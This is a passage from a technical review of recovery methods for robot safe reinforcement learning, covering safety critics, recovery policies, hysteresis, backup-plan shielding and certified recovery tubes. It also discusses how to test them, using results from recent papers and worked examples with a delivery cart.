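Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use neither a target state nor a learned forward model. Their critic scores an action by the worst moment it expects in the rest of the run. It considers whether the robot can see the object, whether the object looks familiar and whether the hand is in a good position to grasp it. If the score of the proposed action is too low, the system changes the action in the direction that raises the score fastest:

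a ← a + η ∇ₐQ(s, a)

This is similar to climbing a density, but the critic's slope directly gives a change in the action, so no inverse model is needed. Training encourages the critic to form a smooth hill around each demonstrated action, because otherwise the slope could be flat or noisy where the robot needs a correction.

The critic learned from about 500 runs per task in a visual replica of the workspace, and about 40% of those runs failed. With the critic's corrections, a real arm consistently completed tasks that it had failed when its surroundings changed during a run. But the critic's score measures whether a grasp is likely to succeed, so it could stay high while the arm's elbow hits a person.

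### Recovery learned from human demonstrations

A robot can learn to recover from human demonstrations instead of by trial and error near a dangerous state. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, collected 150 demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks and 200 for a real arm that inserts a USB connector. In each demonstration, a person remotely steered the robot from a near-failure back to a low-risk region. The recovery policy learned to reduce the critic's risk estimate while staying close to the demonstrated actions.

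Their critic also estimates how much evidence supports its answer. It outputs a risk and three other numbers, ν, α and β, which give the uncertainty

β / (ν(α − 1))

Doubling ν, the amount of evidence, halves the uncertainty. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. A single network computes both in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for a group of networks.

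For each method, Shithil and Liu ran three training sessions on the real arm, each lasting three hours. All the versions with recovery used the same recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the critic and the trigger.

| What triggers recovery | Tasks completed after training | Average unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 71% | 56 |
| Risk from an ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
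| Risk from SEVI's critic | 66% | 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty from SEVI's critic | 83% | 15 |

Adding uncertainty cut unsafe events by about half. In a further test with two different recovery behaviours, it reduced them from 32 to 16 and from 33 to 15, so the choice of behaviour made almost no difference. In Cao and colleagues' battery tests, by contrast, the fallback mattered much more than the safety rule. Their simulated filter normally had accurate positions, while SEVI's critic has to detect danger from images and often misses it, in which case even a better fallback isn't triggered.

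The gain was smaller in a simulated task where an arm carries a nut to a peg. Unsafe events fell from 358 with the ordinary critic to 310. In the USB task, SEVI's critic detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57% when the researchers changed the cable layout or added distracting objects.

Uncertainty can start a recovery, but the recovery policy's reward depends only on risk. Staying close to the demonstrations may lead the robot back to familiar states, but the policy is not rewarded for returning to them.

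### Correcting moderate risk before taking over

Sometimes a small change is enough, and control does not have to be handed over completely. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describe a two-layer guardrail for a nominal policy that cannot be retrained. Its critic outputs both the risk of a collision and a softer cost that rises as the robot approaches an obstacle.

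If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, the guardrail leaves the action alone. At moderate risk, it samples actions close to the nominal one (64 in the maze tests), improves the best few using the critic's gradient, and accepts the result only if the collision risk falls by at least a set amount. When the risk is high and the robot is very close to an obstacle, a network called the *Recovery Actor* instead adds a correction to the nominal action. Its training encourages corrections that point away from the obstacle.

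In the best-known result, a simulated Panda arm had to reach past two plates. Collisions fell from 70% of episodes to none in 100 episodes. The arm still completed every task but took 11% more steps. This result comes from a single training run, and 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

The reported distances are also inconsistent. The thesis defines a collision as a clearance of 20 mm or less, but the average minimum clearance in the collision-free runs was 13.2 mm. The Recovery Actor could start only within 20 mm of a plate, so by the stated definition it could not have acted in any run without a collision. The Panda test therefore provides little evidence of how much recovery contributed.

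Better evidence on combining the layers comes from two simulated mazes and a task in which an arm carries an object over a wall.

| Episodes with a collision | No guardrail | Small corrections only | Recovery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 62% | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| Large maze | 63% | 46% | 51% | 40% |
| Object over a wall | 94% | not tested | 28% | 13% |

Using both layers worked best in every test, and task completion hardly differed between the versions of the guardrail. Small corrections were more useful in the large maze, where the robot spent longer approaching danger. In the wall task, adding them reduced the Recovery Actor's interventions from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode, probably because the arm was in serious danger less often. The wall results come from one training run per version, so chance may account for some of the difference.

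Chen and Nan also tested Recovery RL on the wall task. With a threshold of 0.5, the arm collided in 6% of episodes but never completed the task. With a threshold of 0.8, it completed 92% of tasks but collided in 97% of episodes. With the guardrail, the arm completed 95% of tasks and collided in 13% of episodes. The guardrail's Recovery Actor keeps part of the nominal action, which helps the arm make progress. But if the correction is too small, the robot may still move towards the obstacle, as with CDSA.

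If the guardrail finds no sufficiently safer action, and the robot is not close enough to an obstacle to trigger the Recovery Actor, the robot carries out the nominal action. This gap matters for infeasible decisions, because a robot that cannot find a small correction should move on to a stronger response.

Successful interventions can also bias the critic as it continues to learn. If the guardrail always stops the cart just before the shelf, the new data contain many fast approaches and no crashes. Chen and Nan warn that the critic may gradually come to rate fast approaches as safe, even though only the guardrail prevented a crash.

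### When to return control

Recovery RL and SEVI return control as soon as the nominal policy proposes an action that passes the test, so control can switch rapidly between the two policies. Suppose recovery starts whenever the cart is within 0.60 m of the shelf and ends once it has backed away to 0.61 m. The nominal policy's goal is still the shelf, so it drives the cart forward again. If the cart accelerates and brakes at 0.2 m/s², it changes direction about every 0.45 seconds. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that repeated switching can occur early in training, although it became less frequent as the nominal policy improved. A robot whose nominal policy no longer learns would not get this benefit.

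A common remedy is *hysteresis*, which uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it. *DUGM-R* (Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a small wheeled robot that moves among people in hospital-like corridors. A network scores the risk of a collision within about four seconds if the nominal policy stays in control. Recovery starts when the score reaches 0.634 and ends when it falls to 0.317. Between those values, whichever policy is in control keeps it.

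Feng and colleagues also train the recovery policy to leave the robot where the nominal policy can safely continue to the goal. They reward the recovery policy for lowering the risk score and penalize it if the nominal policy later collides or runs out of time. Without this penalty, the recovery policy could learn to keep the robot in a low-risk corner from which it cannot reach its goal.

In 90 simulated episodes, adding recovery reduced collisions from 25.6% to 13.3% and raised task success from 68.9% to 76.7%, but timeouts rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. In 24 runs on a real TurtleBot3, collisions fell from five to one, while timeouts rose from none to three. The robot eventually reached its goal in all three of those runs, so the main drawback was delay. These results are for the whole recovery system. The contribution of hysteresis is unknown because the researchers did not test the same policy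 with a single threshold.

If the nominal policy keeps repeating its mistake, hysteresis only slows the cycle. A cart that must back away to 0.80 m before the nominal policy resumes changes direction about every two seconds instead of every 0.45, but it may still go back and forth indefinitely. The cart also needs a limit on attempts, such as SafeLoop's rollback budget.

A more direct method is to predict what the nominal policy would do if it regained control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a four-legged robot learning to walk in new ways. Recovery starts when the robot enters a *trigger set*, which includes states where its body tilts by more than about 15° or moves sideways too fast. The recovery policy then keeps control until a simplified physical model predicts that the nominal policy would keep the robot out of the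 trigger set for a certain time.

A simulated robot learned to walk with its feet close together, using different look-ahead times. In 13,600 training runs, it fell 551 times with no look-ahead, 335 times with 0.16 seconds and 204 times with 0.32 seconds. The longest look-ahead nearly doubled the use of the recovery policy, from about 106,000 steps to 194,000, and slightly lowered the task reward. With Recovery RL, the robot fell 603 times and used that method's recovery policy for about 486,000 steps.

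On the real robot, the look-ahead took too much computing time, so Yang and colleagues fixed each recovery at one second. The robot did not fall in 74 minutes of training on two walking tasks, and it fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes of balancing on two legs. They found that a conventional controller, tuned in simulation, recovered the real robot better than their learned policy did.

The handover can cause problems. When the simulated robot learned to pace, moving both legs on one side together, the recovery policy used a different gait. The sudden change made the robot wobble, and it fell in 9.5% of training runs, compared with 2.5% when it learned the narrow walk. An arm could have a similar problem if one policy pulls an object and the next pushes it.

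A sensible rule would combine these ideas. After an infeasible decision, the nominal policy would regain control only if the filter accepts at least one of its new candidates, a forward model predicts that the robot won't need recovery again in the next few seconds, and the state of the objects allows the task to continue. The look-ahead has to cover the robot's stopping time. At 0.60 m/s the cart needs 1.5 seconds to stop, so a look-ahead of 0.32 seconds would miss much of the danger.

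### Recovery policy or inverse model

None of the experiments with Recovery RL, SEVI, the Chalmers guardrail, DUGM-R or the legged robot included an inverse model that steers to a chosen safe state, so they provide no direct evidence about which approach recovers more often or causes less harm. The approaches can still be compared by what each requires.

An inverse model can learn from any recorded movement, with no labels for danger. Training a recovery policy usually requires information about which states are harmful, and often examples of failures or recoveries. SEVI used up to 200 human demonstrations per task, and the risk network in DUGM-R learned from 50,000 simulated episodes. But these data come from the states where recovery matters, and those states are often missing from an inverse model's training data.

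An inverse model is easier to adapt than a learned recovery policy when the definition of safety changes. If the cart must now stay 0.80 m from the shelf instead of 0.50 m, the same inverse model can take it to a new target at 0.90 m. A recovery policy trained with the old limit may stop at 0.60 m, so its designers would have to relabel the data and retrain the critic and the policy. Changing the nominal policy can cause a similar problem in DUGM-R, because the risk score describes what the old nominal policy would have done. The inverse model avoids retraining only if another part of the system can choose a target that satisfies the new rule.

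An explicit target also makes a recovery easier to check. A person or a program can reject a bad target before the robot moves, and the robot can then measure whether it is getting closer to an accepted one. A forward model can test a recovery policy's actions for collisions, but the policy provides no target to compare with the result. If progress is measured only by a falling risk score, the check may repeat the critic's mistakes, because the policy learned from that same critic.

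In unfamiliar states, both the recovery policy and the inverse model will output a command even if it is wrong. Unlike the inverse model, the recovery policy does not need a reachable target, which may not exist if someone has moved the shelf or an object has fallen across the way back. However, a large difference between the target and the predicted result reveals some of the inverse model's errors. An uncertainty estimate can indicate that either network may be wrong, but it does not provide a better action.

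A recovery policy and an inverse model could also work in sequence. The recovery policy, or a simple braking controller, could respond in the first fraction of a second, when there is no time to compare targets. Once the immediate danger has passed, the inverse model could bring the robot and its load to a state from which the task can continue. The first controller would have to leave the robot in a state the inverse model can handle, so this handover would need the same checks as the return to the nominal policy.

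## Checking that a way back exists before each action

The recoveries described so far begin after the filter has rejected every action, and by then the robot may have no way back. A filter can instead look for a way back before each action, by predicting the state the action would lead to and searching for a recovery plan from there. If it finds a plan, the robot stores the plan and carries out the action. If it finds none, the robot drops the action and starts the last plan it stored. In model predictive shielding, a simple version of this method, the plan is always to run one fixed backup policy.

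### Why the robot always has a plan

A recovery plan here is a sequence of permitted actions that satisfies the constraints at every step. It must end in a state from which a simple controller can keep satisfying them indefinitely. For the cart, this means braking to a standstill at least 0.50 m from the shelf and staying there.

A short proof by induction shows that a robot that starts with a plan always has one:

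- At the first decision, the robot holds a valid plan.
- Suppose it holds a valid plan at some later decision. If the filter accepts the proposed action, it has just found a plan that starts from the next state. If the filter rejects the action, the robot carries out the first action of the plan it holds, and the rest of that plan is valid from the next state. When the plan runs out, the simple controller takes over.
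- Either way, the robot holds a valid plan at the next decision.

Such a robot always has an acceptable action, because it can take the next one in its stored plan. The proof doesn't require a good search. If the search misses a plan that exists, the robot may brake unnecessarily, but it still has its old plan.

A learned inverse model would suit this task. It could propose a way back from the predicted state, and a forward model could check the proposal. If the check caught a bad proposal, the robot would perform somewhat worse but be no less safe. None of the systems below uses a learned inverse model in this way.

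Suppose the cart approaches the shelf at 1.0 m/s and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It needs 1.25 m to stop, and it has a valid plan only if it is at least 1.75 m away. The nominal policy would hold the cart's speed, which brings it 0.10 m closer at each step. At 1.90 m the filter accepts this action because the cart will still be 1.80 m away. At 1.80 m the same action would leave the cart 1.70 m away, which is 5 cm too close, so the cart brakes instead. If it completes the plan, it stops 0.55 m from the shelf.

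The cart may not need to complete the plan, because the filter tests the nominal policy's action again at every step. Full braking preserves the 5 cm margin, while holding a speed of v m/s for one more step uses up 0.1v metres of it. After 1.3 seconds of braking, the cart is moving at 0.48 m/s, and the filter allows it to hold that speed for a step because doing so uses only 4.8 cm.

### A plan that works without the cameras

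A stored plan is of little use if it relies on a sensor that has just failed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that estimate their position from camera images with a neural network. The network can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy rain, so the fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on it, such as wheel speed.

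At every step, the controller computes a nominal plan and a fallback plan that share their first action. The fallback plan must end in a *recovery set*, where the robot can stay safe without knowing its full state. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set, because it no longer needs to see obstacles to avoid them. If a monitor detects that the network has become unreliable, the robot follows the fallback plan from the previous step, computed while the position estimate was still good. In some of the simulations, the robot also follows this stored plan when the planner finds no solution.

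Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot satisfies its constraints throughout if three conditions hold. The first planning problem must have a solution, disturbances must stay within known bounds, and the position error must stay within its limit until the alarm. They calibrate the alarm on recorded runs in which the network failed. With n recorded failures and a chosen risk δ, the probability of staying within the constraints is at least

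1 − δ − 1/(n + 1)

provided that conditions match those in the recordings. Guaranteeing 95% therefore takes more than 19 recorded failures.

The tests were all simulated. In one, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It kept a plan for landing on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing plan only after its vision failed came down on the road. In a realistic flight simulator, aircraft taxied along a runway in changing weather. With the guarantee set at 90%, none left the runway, and over 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. The method cannot resume normal operation after an alarm.

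### A plan tested on a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot whose equations of motion are unknown. The method learns them from the robot's experience with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. The filter predicts one step of the nominal policy followed by a series of steps under a backup controller. For each predicted step, it calculates an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The filter allows the action only if every ellipsoid lies within the constraints and the last one lies in a region that the robot never leaves under the backup controller.

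The induction now gives a probability. If the check at step t is wrong with probability at most εₜ, the chance of a violation in T steps is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a safety violation at each of 1,000 steps, so the proof guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe over all the steps. Checking one action at that tolerance by random simulation would take about 46,000 runs for 99% confidence, so the method calculates the ellipsoids directly.

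The guarantee weakens as the robot keeps working. A cart that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. Even with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per decision, the bound on the total risk for the shift exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of about 1 in 29 million per decision.

The proof also assumes a suitable backup controller, a correctly calculated region for it, a well-calibrated model and nearly Gaussian errors. The ellipsoids may be too small, because their size comes from a formula for a single variable. For a system with four state variables and a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, such an ellipsoid contains about 99.89% of a Gaussian distribution rather than the intended 99.999%. The formula is correct for a limit on one variable, so the practical effect may be small.

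In ten simulated tasks, the robots had no safety violations at the end of training, although some occurred earlier, while the model was still inaccurate. The shield intervened at every step on the hopping robot, so the learned policy never controlled it, yet the robot earned the full reward for staying upright. A perfect safety score can therefore mean that the region where the backup controller works is too small for the robot to do anything else. Goodall and Belardinelli did not test the method on hardware.

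### Searching the simulator for a path back

In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, Pflueger and Everett (2025) test whether the robot could undo an action. A simulator predicts the next state, and a planner tries many action sequences from there to find one that returns the robot to its previous state, within a set tolerance. The action passes if the planner finds one.

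The method assumes that a robot can never return from an unsafe state to a safe one, so finding an exact path from the next state back to a safe state proves that the next state is safe. A robot that starts in a safe state and checks every action this way stays safe, provided the simulator is deterministic and accurate. The advantage is that nobody has to specify which states are unsafe.

This assumption fits a robot that falls and cannot get up, but not a clearance rule. If the cart creeps from a clearance of 0.50 m to 0.45 m, it can back out again, so the test would accept the movement.

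Returning to an earlier state is also a demanding test for a moving robot. Suppose the cart is 1.80 m from the shelf and holds its speed of 1.0 m/s for one step. To return to its previous state, it must be back at 1.80 m and approaching the shelf at 1.0 m/s. It would have to stop, reverse to about 3 m from the shelf and speed up again. At full acceleration, the whole manoeuvre takes about ten seconds, while stopping takes only 2.5 seconds. A search that looks only a few seconds ahead would therefore reject many actions after which the cart could still stop safely.

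Pflueger and Everett ran 300,000 short simulations of a vehicle among 15 obstacles. The check never accepted an unsafe action, but with a tolerance of 0.075 it rejected safe ones 264,064 times. Doubling the tolerance cut this to 27,974. A looser tolerance also makes an unsafe action more likely to pass, because the planner only has to get near the earlier state.

In two simulated learning tasks, balancing a pole and keeping a vehicle away from a sinkhole, the protected policy never broke a constraint. An unprotected policy broke one in 77.3% of the pole episodes and 4.6% of the vehicle episodes. The protected policy's rewards were similar to those with a perfect safety check. When no sampled action passed the check, the program ended the run and reset the simulation. A real robot would instead have to follow the return paths it had stored, and Pflueger and Everett did not test this on hardware.

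### Certified recovery tubes

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, replace the search for a plan with a distance measurement. Before the robot runs, its designers choose a recovery controller and a cautious path for it to follow. They then calculate a *recovery tube*, a region around the path in which the controller provably brings the robot closer to it:

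L(t) ≤ L(0) · e^(−γt)

Here L is the robot's distance from the path, t is the time since the recovery controller took over, and γ is the guaranteed rate. The distance can combine errors in position and speed. Every state in the tube must satisfy the constraints, and the recovery commands must stay within the motors' limits. If both conditions hold, the robot can run any other controller inside the tube, but it must switch to the recovery controller before leaving.

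The proof also gives the size of the errors that the method can tolerate. If disturbances and model errors push the robot away from the path at a rate of at most D, it stays inside a tube of radius r as long as

D ≤ γr

In a simulated quadrotor test, γ was 0.14 per second. The distance is then guaranteed to halve in about five seconds, and the errors may push the robot outwards by at most 14% of the tube's radius per second.

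Berrueta and colleagues also tested the method on a full-scale driverless racecar, in the rain and at speeds of up to 20 m/s. The car followed an aggressive racing line, with a cautious line as its recovery path. If e is the car's sideways distance from the cautious line in metres and ė is the rate at which that distance changes, the car is in the tube while

0.5e² + 1.5ė² ≤ 1

A car 1.0 m from the line and drifting away at 0.5 m/s has a score of 0.875, so its recovery is still guaranteed. At 0.7 m/s, its score is 1.235 and it is outside the tube. The software predicted the car's motion five seconds ahead and switched before the car was predicted to leave the tube.

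In a 30-minute run, the car made eight recoveries, all of which brought it back close to the cautious line. Eight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. In the one recovery that the paper describes in detail, the car used at most half of the permitted score, so it did not test the edge of the tube. The onboard software also used approximations of the full calculation. The certificate covers only the switch to recovery, not the car's return to the aggressive line.

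### What the guarantee depends on

Like the certified stop in Zhong and colleagues' ladder, these guarantees hold only while the model, the disturbance bound and the sensor readings are right, and small errors can break them. If a wet floor reduces braking from 0.40 to 0.38 m/s², the cart that starts to brake at 1.80 m stops 0.48 m from the shelf and breaks its clearance rule. If the sensor reads the distance 6 cm too long, the cart breaks the rule even on a dry floor.

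The designer can allow for such errors, but the robot then works more slowly. If the filter assumes braking of only 0.35 m/s², the cart needs 1.93 m instead of 1.75 m at 1.0 m/s, so it has to brake 18 cm earlier every time, even on a dry floor.

A robot can still fail when its safety filter is backed by a proof. The filter in *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) checks whether a four-legged robot could brake to a halt without hitting any of 120 obstacle points from its laser scanner. It tests 20 moments along the predicted stop. The proof applies to an idealised model under continuous control and covers the predicted stop only at those moments. In the simulated layout least like the training maps, 38.6% of episodes ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall.

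On a real robot, the system completed 22 of 30 trials in one layout and 23 of 30 in another, while the best competing methods completed 19 and 5, respectively. The experiments do not show which assumption failed in the unsuccessful runs. In simulation, successful runs generally took longer than those with filters that check only the present moment, which also suggests that keeping a way back slows the robot down.

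A change in the surroundings can also break the induction. A stored plan avoids the obstacles the robot knew about when it made the plan, so a newly visible one may block it. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates several fallback manoeuvres in parallel and tests each against the latest map. If an obstacle blocks the way left, the robot may still be able to go right. The guarantee usually covers only a limited time ahead, and the robot needs another response if every manoeuvre fails. The researchers ran the system on a real wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a real quadrotor among virtual obstacles.

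Berrueta and colleagues answer part of the objection by certifying only the recovery controller. Their guarantee does not require a model of the deployed controller, which does the task and may be hard to model because it is learned or aggressive. In 7 of 20 simulated quadrotor flights, the robot reached the edge of its tube earlier than predicted, and switching to the recovery controller there still worked every time.

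Filters based on a backup policy share this advantage, but some mix backup commands into the task and slow the robot down. The tube method leaves the deployed controller's commands unchanged until the switch. In the 20 flights past an obstacle of uncertain size, neither the tube method nor a backup control barrier function led to a collision. With the tube method, the robot reached the goal in 22.5% less time but passed closer to the obstacle, with a minimum clearance of 0.15 m, compared with 0.23 m for the barrier function.

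This answer reduces the modelling problem but does not remove it. Recovery starts from whatever state the deployed controller has reached. On a wet track, the tyres may already be close to losing their grip, so the recovery controller needs a good model of the conditions that are hardest to model. Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the recovery certificate.

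A tube can also leave out states from which the robot could have recovered. In a two-variable example with a known exact answer, the best tube covered 83% of the area in which the robot could stay safe.

### After the assumptions have failed

Suppose someone pushes the shelf closer to the cart, so that the cart is now 0.40 m away and rolling towards it at 0.2 m/s. The cart is already inside its 0.50 m minimum distance, so it has no valid plan and the induction no longer applies. It needs a method that can start from a state that violates the constraints.

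The predictive control barrier function of Wabersich and Zeilinger, whose filter softens the constraints when no plan can satisfy them, is designed for this. It assigns each state x the smallest total violation that any permitted plan of N steps can achieve from there:

V(x) = min (ξ₀ + ξ₁ + … + ξ_(N−1) + α ξ_N)

Here ξ₀ to ξ_(N−1) measure how far each planned state breaks the constraints, ξ_N measures how far the final state lies outside a known safe set, and α is a large weight. If an ordinary recovery plan exists, V is zero.

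The table shows the cart moving away from the shelf at its maximum acceleration of 0.4 m/s², with planned states half a second apart. For simplicity, it omits the gradual constraint tightening that the proof requires.

| Time | Distance from shelf | Speed | Present shortfall | Total planned shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.40 m | 0.2 m/s towards | 0.10 m | 0.35 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.35 m | 0 | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
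| 1.0 s | 0.40 m | 0.2 m/s away | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.55 m | 0.4 m/s away | 0 | 0 |

The cart cannot stop instantly, so the current shortfall grows at first, but the total planned shortfall decreases from the first step. The filter can therefore accept the right response, full acceleration away from the shelf, which an ordinary control barrier function would reject.

The method still needs an accurate model and a recoverable starting state. It also adds different kinds of violation into one total, so the designer has to decide how a centimetre of lost clearance compares with a newton of force on someone's hand. The designer could relax the clearance rule but keep the force limit fixed. The planner may then find no solution again, and the robot would have to use its prepared stop or the least harmful action available.

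## How recovery is tested and how it fails

A proof of recovery holds only while its assumptions do, so engineers also have to test what the robot does when those assumptions fail. A badly designed test can make a weak recovery method look good, for example by starting the robot in easy states or by counting only collisions as failures.

### What to measure

Suppose two carts each attempt 100 deliveries to the shelf, along an aisle where people often get in the way. When the filter rejects every action, one cart stops and stays there until someone fetches it. The other backs away and tries again. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

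| | Stops and stays | Backs away and retries |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 2 |
| Deliveries completed | 40 | 90 |
| Trips that end with the cart stuck in the aisle | 59 | 8 |

The cart that stays put has fewer collisions, but mainly because it isn't doing its job. While it stands in the aisle, it may also block a fire exit, a harm that a collision count doesn't measure. In one of Chen and Nan's tests, Recovery RL with a low threshold similarly prevented most collisions, but the arm never completed its task.

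A test should report harm and task success separately rather than as a ratio, because extra deliveries do not make up for an injury. The measure of harm should also reflect severity, as the harm function in FAITH does.

Besides Zhong and colleagues' fallback frequency, a test should report three measures of the recovery itself:

- *Completion rate* is the share of recoveries that reach the safe set before a deadline.
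- *Time to safety* is how long a recovery takes to get there.
- *Relapse rate* is the share of recoveries after which the robot soon needs another, for example within ten seconds of the nominal policy regaining control.

A completion rate means little without a relapse rate, because a cart near a shelf can keep switching between its nominal and recovery policies, completing every recovery without ever getting away from the shelf. An average time to safety leaves out recoveries that never finish. If eight recoveries take two seconds each and two never end, the average is still two seconds, so it is more informative to report that eight out of ten recoveries finished within two seconds.

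### Comparing two versions of a robot

Suppose a robot causes harm in 30 of 200 runs without a recovery and in 18 of 200 runs with one. If the two sets of runs started from different arrangements of objects, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6.5% of the time, so the benefit is uncertain.

In *paired runs*, both versions start from the same 200 arrangements. Suppose the recovery prevents harm in 14 of them, causes harm in 2 and makes no difference in the other 184. The totals are still 30 and 18. But if the recovery had no effect overall, each of the 16 changed runs would be equally likely to improve or worsen, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. Pairing also identifies the two runs that the recovery made worse, so engineers can find out why.

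A simulator can restore the same state exactly, but with a real robot, people have to put the objects back by hand. They should also alternate between the versions being compared, so that a draining battery or changing daylight does not favour one of them.

If a new system has both a better critic and a better recovery policy, comparing it with the old system cannot show which one helped. Researchers therefore remove or replace one component at a time, as Cao and colleagues did when they changed the fallback but kept the safety rule.

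### Adding pushes and sensor errors

Testers can disturb the robot to find out how much it can tolerate. Suppose a push sets the cart rolling towards the shelf from 0.70 m away. If the push gives it a speed of 0.30 m/s, full braking stops it about 0.59 m from the shelf. At 0.40 m/s it stops exactly on the 0.50 m line, and at 0.50 m/s it stops at about 0.39 m. A test that used only the gentlest push would miss this limit, so testers should increase the push until recovery fails. They should also vary its timing, because a push that is harmless at 0.70 m can take the cart over the line from 0.55 m.

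Tests also need a variety of sensor errors, both random and constant. If a distance sensor makes a new random error of 2 cm at each reading, averaging ten readings reduces the error to about 0.6 cm, but averaging does not help if the sensor always reads 2 cm too far. Even small errors can matter. Bolla found that shifts of a few millimetres removed much of a filter's benefit.

The hardest errors to handle are those caused by the danger itself. If an arm knocks over a box, for example, the box may block the camera. Adding the same amount of noise throughout a run would not reproduce this error.

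Whatever the error, the test has to check the result against the robot's true state, which the simulator or a separate camera can provide. If the test relies on the robot's own estimate, it will count a success when the robot wrongly estimates that it is in the safe set.

### Starting from states the robot actually enters

To show with 95% confidence that a recovery fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 recoveries without a failure. If the filter rejects every action in only one run out of 50, collecting them takes about 15,000 ordinary runs. Starting the robot in a dangerous state is much quicker, but the designer may choose easier states than the robot reaches in ordinary runs.

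In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) instead recorded the states that simulated robots entered. Their method trains robots to walk by trial and error while keeping falls rare. When a robot's body is too high, too low or tilted too far, a recovery policy takes over and tries to return it to a normal standing position. The researchers had trained this policy separately, from random poses. For two of the robots, those poses excluded lying face down, although this can happen in use.

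Each time the robot left its safe region, its state was recorded. The recovery policy was then restarted from every recorded state to count how often it finished without a fall. In the full method, the main policy also learns to copy the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. The full method was compared with a version that lacks this step.

| Simulated robot | Exits, full method | Recoveries completed, full method | Exits, without copying | Recoveries completed, without copying |
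|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, moves in a flat plane) | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Go1 (model of a commercial four-legged robot) | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

Recovery worked 70% to 91% of the time on Ant and 97% to 100% on the other two robots. Daneshmand and colleagues think Ant's recovery policy is weaker because its training penalised strong motor commands, which the robot needs to right itself.

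Both versions of Ant used the same recovery policy, so the gap between 91% and 70% probably comes from differences in the states where it had to take over. But each figure comes from a single training run, and another run could give a different gap. If those states do explain the gap, a completion rate depends on the nominal policy as well as the recovery policy, and testers need to record new states whenever the nominal policy or the filter changes.

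The number of exits matters as much as the completion rate. On Ant, the full method failed to recover about 1,400 times, and the version without copying failed about 10,400 times. The completion rates alone don't show this sevenfold difference.

The high rates on the other robots may overstate how much the recovery policy helps. The safe region is deliberately conservative, so a robot often leaves it without being about to fall, and some of these robots might have stayed upright without the policy. The rates also do not measure relapse, because a recovery ends as soon as the robot re-enters the safe region, and a new one begins if it leaves again.

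Daneshmand and colleagues recommend a stricter test before any training begins, in which the recovery policy starts from states where the robot would otherwise fall. On a simulated two-legged robot called Walker2D, this test predicted how well a recovery policy would work in training, but the reward the policy had earned in its own training did not. Recovery policies that were too weak led to about three times as many falls as using no recovery policy.

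The average time to reach safety also varied widely, from about 0.2 seconds on Go1 and 0.25 seconds on HalfCheetah to 8 seconds on Ant.

### How failed recoveries lead to more of them

An unreliable recovery policy can create a feedback loop during training. The robot leaves its safe region, and the recovery policy takes over but fails. The main policy learns little about avoiding that unsafe state, so the robot soon enters it again.

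With standard training and no recovery policy, Ant fell about 38,000 times on average. It fell more often, up to about 55,000 times, when the researchers added the recovery policy and the rules for learning from recoveries used in two earlier methods, Recovery RL and Yang and colleagues' work on legged robots. With SafeExplorer, it fell 866 times. These tests replaced the earlier methods' own triggers for recovery, so they do not show how the original systems would have performed.

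Copying successful recoveries seems to break the cycle, because the main policy learns to regain balance itself. To check this, the researchers switched off the recovery policy after training, since a robot that the recovery policy keeps rescuing can otherwise look the same as one that has learned to stay upright. Ant then fell 90 times on average in the evaluation with SafeExplorer's main policy, 460 times with the next-best version and 939 times with the policy from standard training.

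Training Ant's recovery policy caused 17,723 falls. If these are counted, the method reduces falls twofold compared with standard training, rather than 43-fold. The number of these falls per robot drops if many later training runs share the same recovery policy, and the first phase can take place in simulation.

The results of tests that remove one component can also depend heavily on luck. One version of the method earned an average reward of 3,870 on HalfCheetah over five training runs, but only 2,608 over a separate set of ten. A researcher who ran only the first five could have attributed the method's performance to the wrong component.

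A robot can still get into a similar cycle after it has finished learning, because a failed recovery or a series of filter interventions can leave it in a state unlike those its nominal policy was trained on.

### Failure-Aware RL and FailureBench

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, count failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Their benchmark, FailureBench, has four tasks for a simulated arm. In two of them, the arm pushes a puck or hits a ball without letting it leave a marked area. In the other two, it pushes a fragile object around a wall or another object past a vase.

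In their system, a policy that has already learned from demonstrations continues to improve by trial and error. Before each action, a world model predicts the next H steps under that policy and calculates

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴴc_H

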